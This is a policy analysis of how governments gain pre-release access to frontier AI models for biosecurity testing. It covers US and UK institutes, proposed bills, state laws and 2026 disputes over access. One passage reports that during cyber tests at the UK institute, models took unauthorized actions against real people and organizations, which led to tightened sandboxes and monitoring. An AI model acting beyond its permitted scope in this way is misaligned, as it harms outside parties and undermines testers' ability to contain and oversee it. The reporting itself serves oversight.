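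Amodei would go further in one respect and let the government stop a release. In June 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had supported state transparency laws, but that the risks had now arrived and warranted binding rules like those for aircraft. Anthropic's framework (2026) would require developers to test their most capable models, bring in outside evaluators, and disclose results and incidents. It lists biological weapons as one of four categories of catastrophic risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes stationing evaluators inside AI companies, letting the government block risky training, and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. The plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

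OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's June framework. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator could not block a release, a difference that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats as central. The power to block a release affects the information companies provide as well as enforcement. If a company only has to report what it finds, an alarming test result is somewhat embarrassing. If the same result can keep a product off the market, the company has a much stronger reason to design easy tests or describe the findings mildly. Outside testers are therefore more important when results can block a release than when companies only have to report them.

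The best argument for keeping access voluntary is that, under the Belfer Center's plan, the body that now asks companies to volunteer their weaknesses would write the rules they could be punished for breaking. Companies might then route every document through their lawyers, and the daily exchanges of 2025 could become slower and more guarded. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues try to limit this damage by offering tax credits, preference in government contracts, and protection from liability to companies that exceed the minimum. They also acknowledge that the government cannot keep up with the technology without industry's help. These incentives might preserve some goodwill, and a legal duty would at least secure a minimum of information from companies that would not share it voluntarily.

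### Obernolte's bill

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has proposed a more cautious bill. The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would prevent a commerce secretary from simply closing the US center, and would leave access voluntary. Obernolte introduced it with one Democratic and three Republican colleagues on 18 June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026).

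As introduced, the bill tells the center to set up a process for "voluntary agreements" with developers and evaluators. These would cover classified and unclassified tests for risks to national security, including biological threats. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) contains several other provisions that would affect biosecurity information:

- **Confidentiality.** The center could not publish what a company gives it without the company's consent, and the public could not obtain it under freedom-of-information law.
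- **No regulatory use.** Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the company's related activities.
- **Foreign partners.** The center could share information with similar institutes abroad, except in countries that US law treats as adversaries. This would cover the UK institute.
- **Consultation.** The center would have to consult the energy, defense and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. The bill does not name the health department, although the director could add it.

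The ban on regulatory use would write into law the idea that the center should be a technical partner. A company could show the center a dangerous result without giving a regulator evidence against the company. The drawback is that if a company told the center that its model gave effective help with a pathogen, no US authority could use that information to restrict the activity in question. The bill would not change reporting requirements in other laws, so a regulator could still get the facts if one of those laws required the company to report them.

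The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June. It authorizes $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, twice the center's current budget, although the section creating the center would expire five years after enactment. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the original text's limit of 15 specially recruited technical experts.

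The bill is apparently still in committee. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, listed it there in August, and there is no sign of a floor vote since. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will be taking over the majority by then, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026), but the bill has support from both parties, so it has a reasonable chance of returning.

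Obernolte's other proposals would impose duties on developers. Under the Great American AI Act, a draft written with the Democrat Lori Trahan, leading developers would have to report accidents to the center and could pay $1 million for each violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. They would also have to hire a private auditor licensed by the center. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the auditor would see company materials and send its audits to the center. In July, Obernolte and colleagues introduced a narrower bill based on the draft, the FRONTIER Act, which keeps independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

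Together, these bills would make audits compulsory and leave the government's own model tests voluntary. The audits would not replace those tests, because auditors under the draft act would check whether a company follows its safety framework and whether that framework is adequate. A company could pass without ever giving a government biologist a model with its safeguards removed.

### Independent assessors

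A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can avoid a strict one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from industry to pay for audits, and decide which firm examines which developer. The fee scheme would be opt-in, so the clearinghouse would not by itself cover companies that chose to stay out.

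The federation prefers private auditors under public supervision partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. The same concern applies to the US center, which has drawn closer to the White House. If the center came under political pressure over its tests, an assessor outside government might be more willing than the center to publish an unwelcome result.

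SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports similar problems from the assessor's side. Developers differ in how much access they give, companies often set the scope of the tests, and nobody requires them to act on the findings. SecureBio proposes that the federal government require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or uses. Developers that accepted testing and addressed the risks would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio evaluates AI models, so it stands to gain from this proposal, but it also has direct experience of the current arrangements.

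Private assessors cannot fully replace the government in biology, because they lack its classified knowledge. Private firms could test safeguards and ordinary laboratory skills while the center and its partners handle the most sensitive questions. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends something close to that role for the center. The center would lead tests of specialized biological design tools with help from the TRAINS Taskforce, on a budget that matches its responsibilities.

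### The legal duties so far

Governments have already required companies to report some safety information, though usually to other bodies.

| Measure | What companies must report | To whom | Is biology covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | Training, ownership and test results of powerful models | US Commerce Department | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessments and serious incidents, for the most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Office | Yes |
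| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks and model reports; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | The public; incidents go to state authorities | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The public; incidents go to the state | Yes |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar information, with annual independent audits from 2028 | The public and state authorities | Probably, as the law resembles the other two |
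| US task force statement, 9 October 2026 | Security incidents involving AI models | Not specified | Not specified |

None of the five laws and orders names either institute as the recipient. Biden's order came closest, because the US institute belonged to the Commerce Department. The order required test results on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain. It was still in force when OpenAI and Anthropic signed their memoranda in August 2024, so a legal duty to report existed alongside the early voluntary agreements. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but both companies kept cooperating with the testers that year.

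State laws are now the main source of binding safety duties in the United States. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe the California and New York laws, which rely on published plans and incident reports. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the 72-hour deadline for reports in New York. The institutes can read the published plans like anyone else, but the plans are unlikely to contain the most sensitive biological findings, and a worrying test result does not necessarily count as an incident. The Illinois audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first for a US state, may eventually reveal more.

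Congress could also remove these duties by passing the Great American AI Act, which might override all three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would accept an override only if the federal law protected the public at least as well on biological testing, transparency and incident reporting.

The task force's statement is the hardest to assess. Reuters reported that developers "must report security incidents" but did not specify a recipient, deadline or penalty. A stolen model would presumably count as a security incident, but a user asking for help with a virus might not.

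Even a detailed law can leave the important choices to companies. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks, and a voluntary code explains how. But in October 2026, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the research organization GovAI, found that developers still have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate those risks and what they tell the EU AI Office. Their methods, comparison groups and report formats differ, so officials struggle to compare results across companies. Testing also focuses less on model versions for approved users, which may have different biological risks from the public product. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold, similar to the triggers that Panjabi wants governments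 to agree on in advance.

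## How the voluntary arrangements have held up, and what a law would change

The case for a legal duty depends partly on whether companies keep giving access without a law, whether the US center is a stable and independent recipient of sensitive information, whether biology remains a government priority, and whether the testers handle powerful models safely. Events in 2026 help answer these questions.

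### Do companies keep giving access?

Until September 2026, the voluntary arrangements mostly grew. The US center had agreements with two developers in 2024 and five by May 2026, and the UK institute had added partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. No company had publicly withdrawn from an agreement with either body.

Meanwhile, the US government had begun to decide who could use American models. ITPro reported that it temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, which cut off foreign users. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model.

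On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK institute. This was the first time the company had left the institute out, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the institute had tested. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

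Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked the two companies to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

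The stated reason was cybersecurity. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Nobody mentioned biology, but holding back a whole model also delays its biological tests.

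Anthropic designed Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity and life sciences, relaxed its safeguards, and offered it only to approved users. GovAI had warned that such versions get less testing, and British testers did not test this one before its launch.

It is unclear how far this was Anthropic's own choice. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that a White House order had prompted the company to restrict the model. Other reports describe a request rather than an order, and the press learned of it only three weeks after the launch. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to US organizations and that it was working with the US government to expand access. The government therefore probably influenced the decision.

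There is also some doubt about Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a second model that month, but neither company had confirmed this to ITPro.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access. He said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the change, according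 to The Straits Times.

Access seems to have resumed. In December, the UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model the institute had missed. The results came from alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They do not show whether the institute also tested the model's biological abilities.

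Supporters of voluntary access can fairly say that companies remained willing to cooperate after the episode. But they assume that companies are free to decide. OpenAI and Anthropic could legally refuse a request, but they had just seen the same government use export controls. The US government can put pressure on these companies whether or not testing is voluntary. The UK government has much less to bargain with, and in September it had to rely on lobbying.

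A US law requiring companies to submit models to the US center would not have helped the British. A British law might have applied to models sold in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to US organizations. If the two governments gave an American company conflicting orders, it would probably obey the US government.

### Is the US center stable and independent?

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the center and fired that person within days, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, took over the same month. He had resigned by 20 July, after three months.

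A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood Chris Fall's appointment as CAISI director to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none in November.

The White House was also becoming more involved. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier, according to Reuters' summary of the report. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce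 Department and a need for the center's leaders to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

The Associated Press gave a less reassuring account on 8 November. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. Its statement referred instead to the president's new AI task force and a report on risks he had commissioned from his science advisers.

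Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. The center was already exposed to politics, since it has always answered to the commerce secretary, a political appointee. No one has pointed to a finding that the White House changed. OpenAI apparently still finds the center useful, since the company has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

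Even so, the planned reporting line creates a conflict. Cairncross's office asked companies to hold their models back from Britain, and he would supervise some of the officials who test those models. If the center found that a model gave dangerous help with a pathogen, the result might reach the president's advisers quickly, but those advisers would also have a say in whether British testers, Congress or the public heard about it.

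This is harder to check now that publication has ended, because outsiders cannot tell whether the center withheld a result or never ran the test.

### Does biology keep its place?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second route by which the US government can see models early. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how it works:

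1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber abilities.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
4. If the model counts, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
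5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order says it does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency lead the work. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only has to be consulted.

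The order does not mention biology. The definition would cover a model that could write dangerous software, whatever its biological capabilities, but not a specialized biological model that could not hack. For a general-purpose model that is strong in both fields, the government could also use the 30 days to examine its biological capabilities, though the order does not assign that task to anyone.

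Biology does not seem to have been added since. Officials finalized the framework for developers in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still described the assessment as one of cyber capabilities. The unpublished framework could contain a biological threshold, but there is no public sign of one.

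Two reviews of the order found weaknesses that would also matter if officials extended the scheme to biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposed using federally contracted research centers, such as MITRE's, as outside assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision.

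Biological risk still gets some official attention. The US center's own remit is broader and still includes biosecurity and chemical weapons alongside cybersecurity, and its agreements with developers do not depend on the order. Jones reported that the government also helped Anthropic develop a program that checks life-science users before they get access to Mythos 5.1.

The best recent evidence of the center's work outside cybersecurity is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released in October 2026. Scale developed it under a February 2025 research agreement with the center. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry.

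DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesizing molecules. The questions are realistic, and their answers could help either a legitimate chemist or an attacker, whereas earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

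Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The results on safeguards were more worrying, because models' assessments of a question's dual-use risk often differed from experts', and models usually answered even questions they had identified as possibly dangerous. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when they assessed the risk as high and the benefit as low, but found no such pattern.

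DualChem provides useful evidence about chemical safeguards, but it cannot replace a biological test, because knowing how to make a compound is different from knowing how to grow and handle a virus. Like other question-based benchmarks, it also does not measure uplift in the laboratory. Scale says it could build similar tests in other fields, and a biological version would fill an obvious gap. DualChem took about 20 months from the announcement of the partnership.

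Biology is still part of the center's formal mission, but the White House's 2026 scheme does not include it. A company could comply fully with the order by giving the government a month's access to a new model, and never be asked about pathogens.

### Do the testers handle powerful models safely?

In July 2026, models took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cyber tests at the UK institute, although AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm.

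The institute declared an incident and ended the tests, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It made the problem public in August. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

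The AI Security Institute has also tightened the security of its evaluations, improved its monitoring, and strengthened its sandboxes, the closed computer environments meant to contain a model during a test. On 1 October it published an update on these changes and the remaining work. Three weeks later, it and Anthropic released on the same day separate analyses of the models' behavior, which shows that the incident had not ended their cooperation.

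The incident gives companies reason to be cautious about handing over models with their safeguards removed. It also weakens the assumption that a government tester is automatically a safe place for a dangerous model. In the institute's favor, it found the problem itself, disclosed it, and made changes that addressed the conditions that had allowed it.

Biological tests carry a somewhat different danger. A model may not need the open internet to answer questions about a laboratory protocol, but its answers could help an attacker if they leaked. The Congressional Research Service similarly says of the executive order that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems gives attackers a target. Butcher reported that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, told The Guardian that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their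 models.

A legal duty would give testers access to more models, including some from companies that would rather not share them. Any law that compels access should therefore also set security standards for the people who receive it.

### What a duty on companies would have prevented

Most of the failures of 2026 began in governments, so a legal duty on companies would not address them. It would help more with less visible problems, such as developers that never signed an agreement and companies that keep reports of misuse to themselves.

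Congress could use the law that establishes the US center to address some of the other failures. But access would stay voluntary under Obernolte's bill, so the White House could still ask companies to withhold models from Britain.

Preventing that would take a firmer agreement between the two countries. Their 2024 partnership already provided for shared access to models, but it did not stop the September request. A new agreement could limit how long a US review may delay British testing and require notice before either side suspends access. A president determined to break the agreement could probably still do so.

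| Failure | Would a duty on companies have prevented it? | Where the remedy lies |
|---|---|---|
| Some developers have no testing agreement with the US center | Yes, if the law covered them | A duty on companies |
| Companies have no known regular route for reporting biological misuse to the institutes | Yes, if the law required reports and named an institute as recipient | A duty on companies |
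| Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing | Probably not, as only US organizations could use the model | An agreement between the two countries |
| The White House asked companies to hold models from British testers | No | An agreement between the two countries, with a time limit on US reviews |
| The US center has no permanent director and is moving closer to the White House | No | Rules for the center on appointments and reporting lines |
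| The US center stopped publishing research | No | A rule that the center must publish summaries, with exceptions for dangerous details |
| The 2026 executive order covers only cyber ability | Only if the duty named biology | A biological threshold in the government's framework, or a law that requires biological tests |
| Models acted outside the UK institute's cyber tests | No | Security rules for the testing body |
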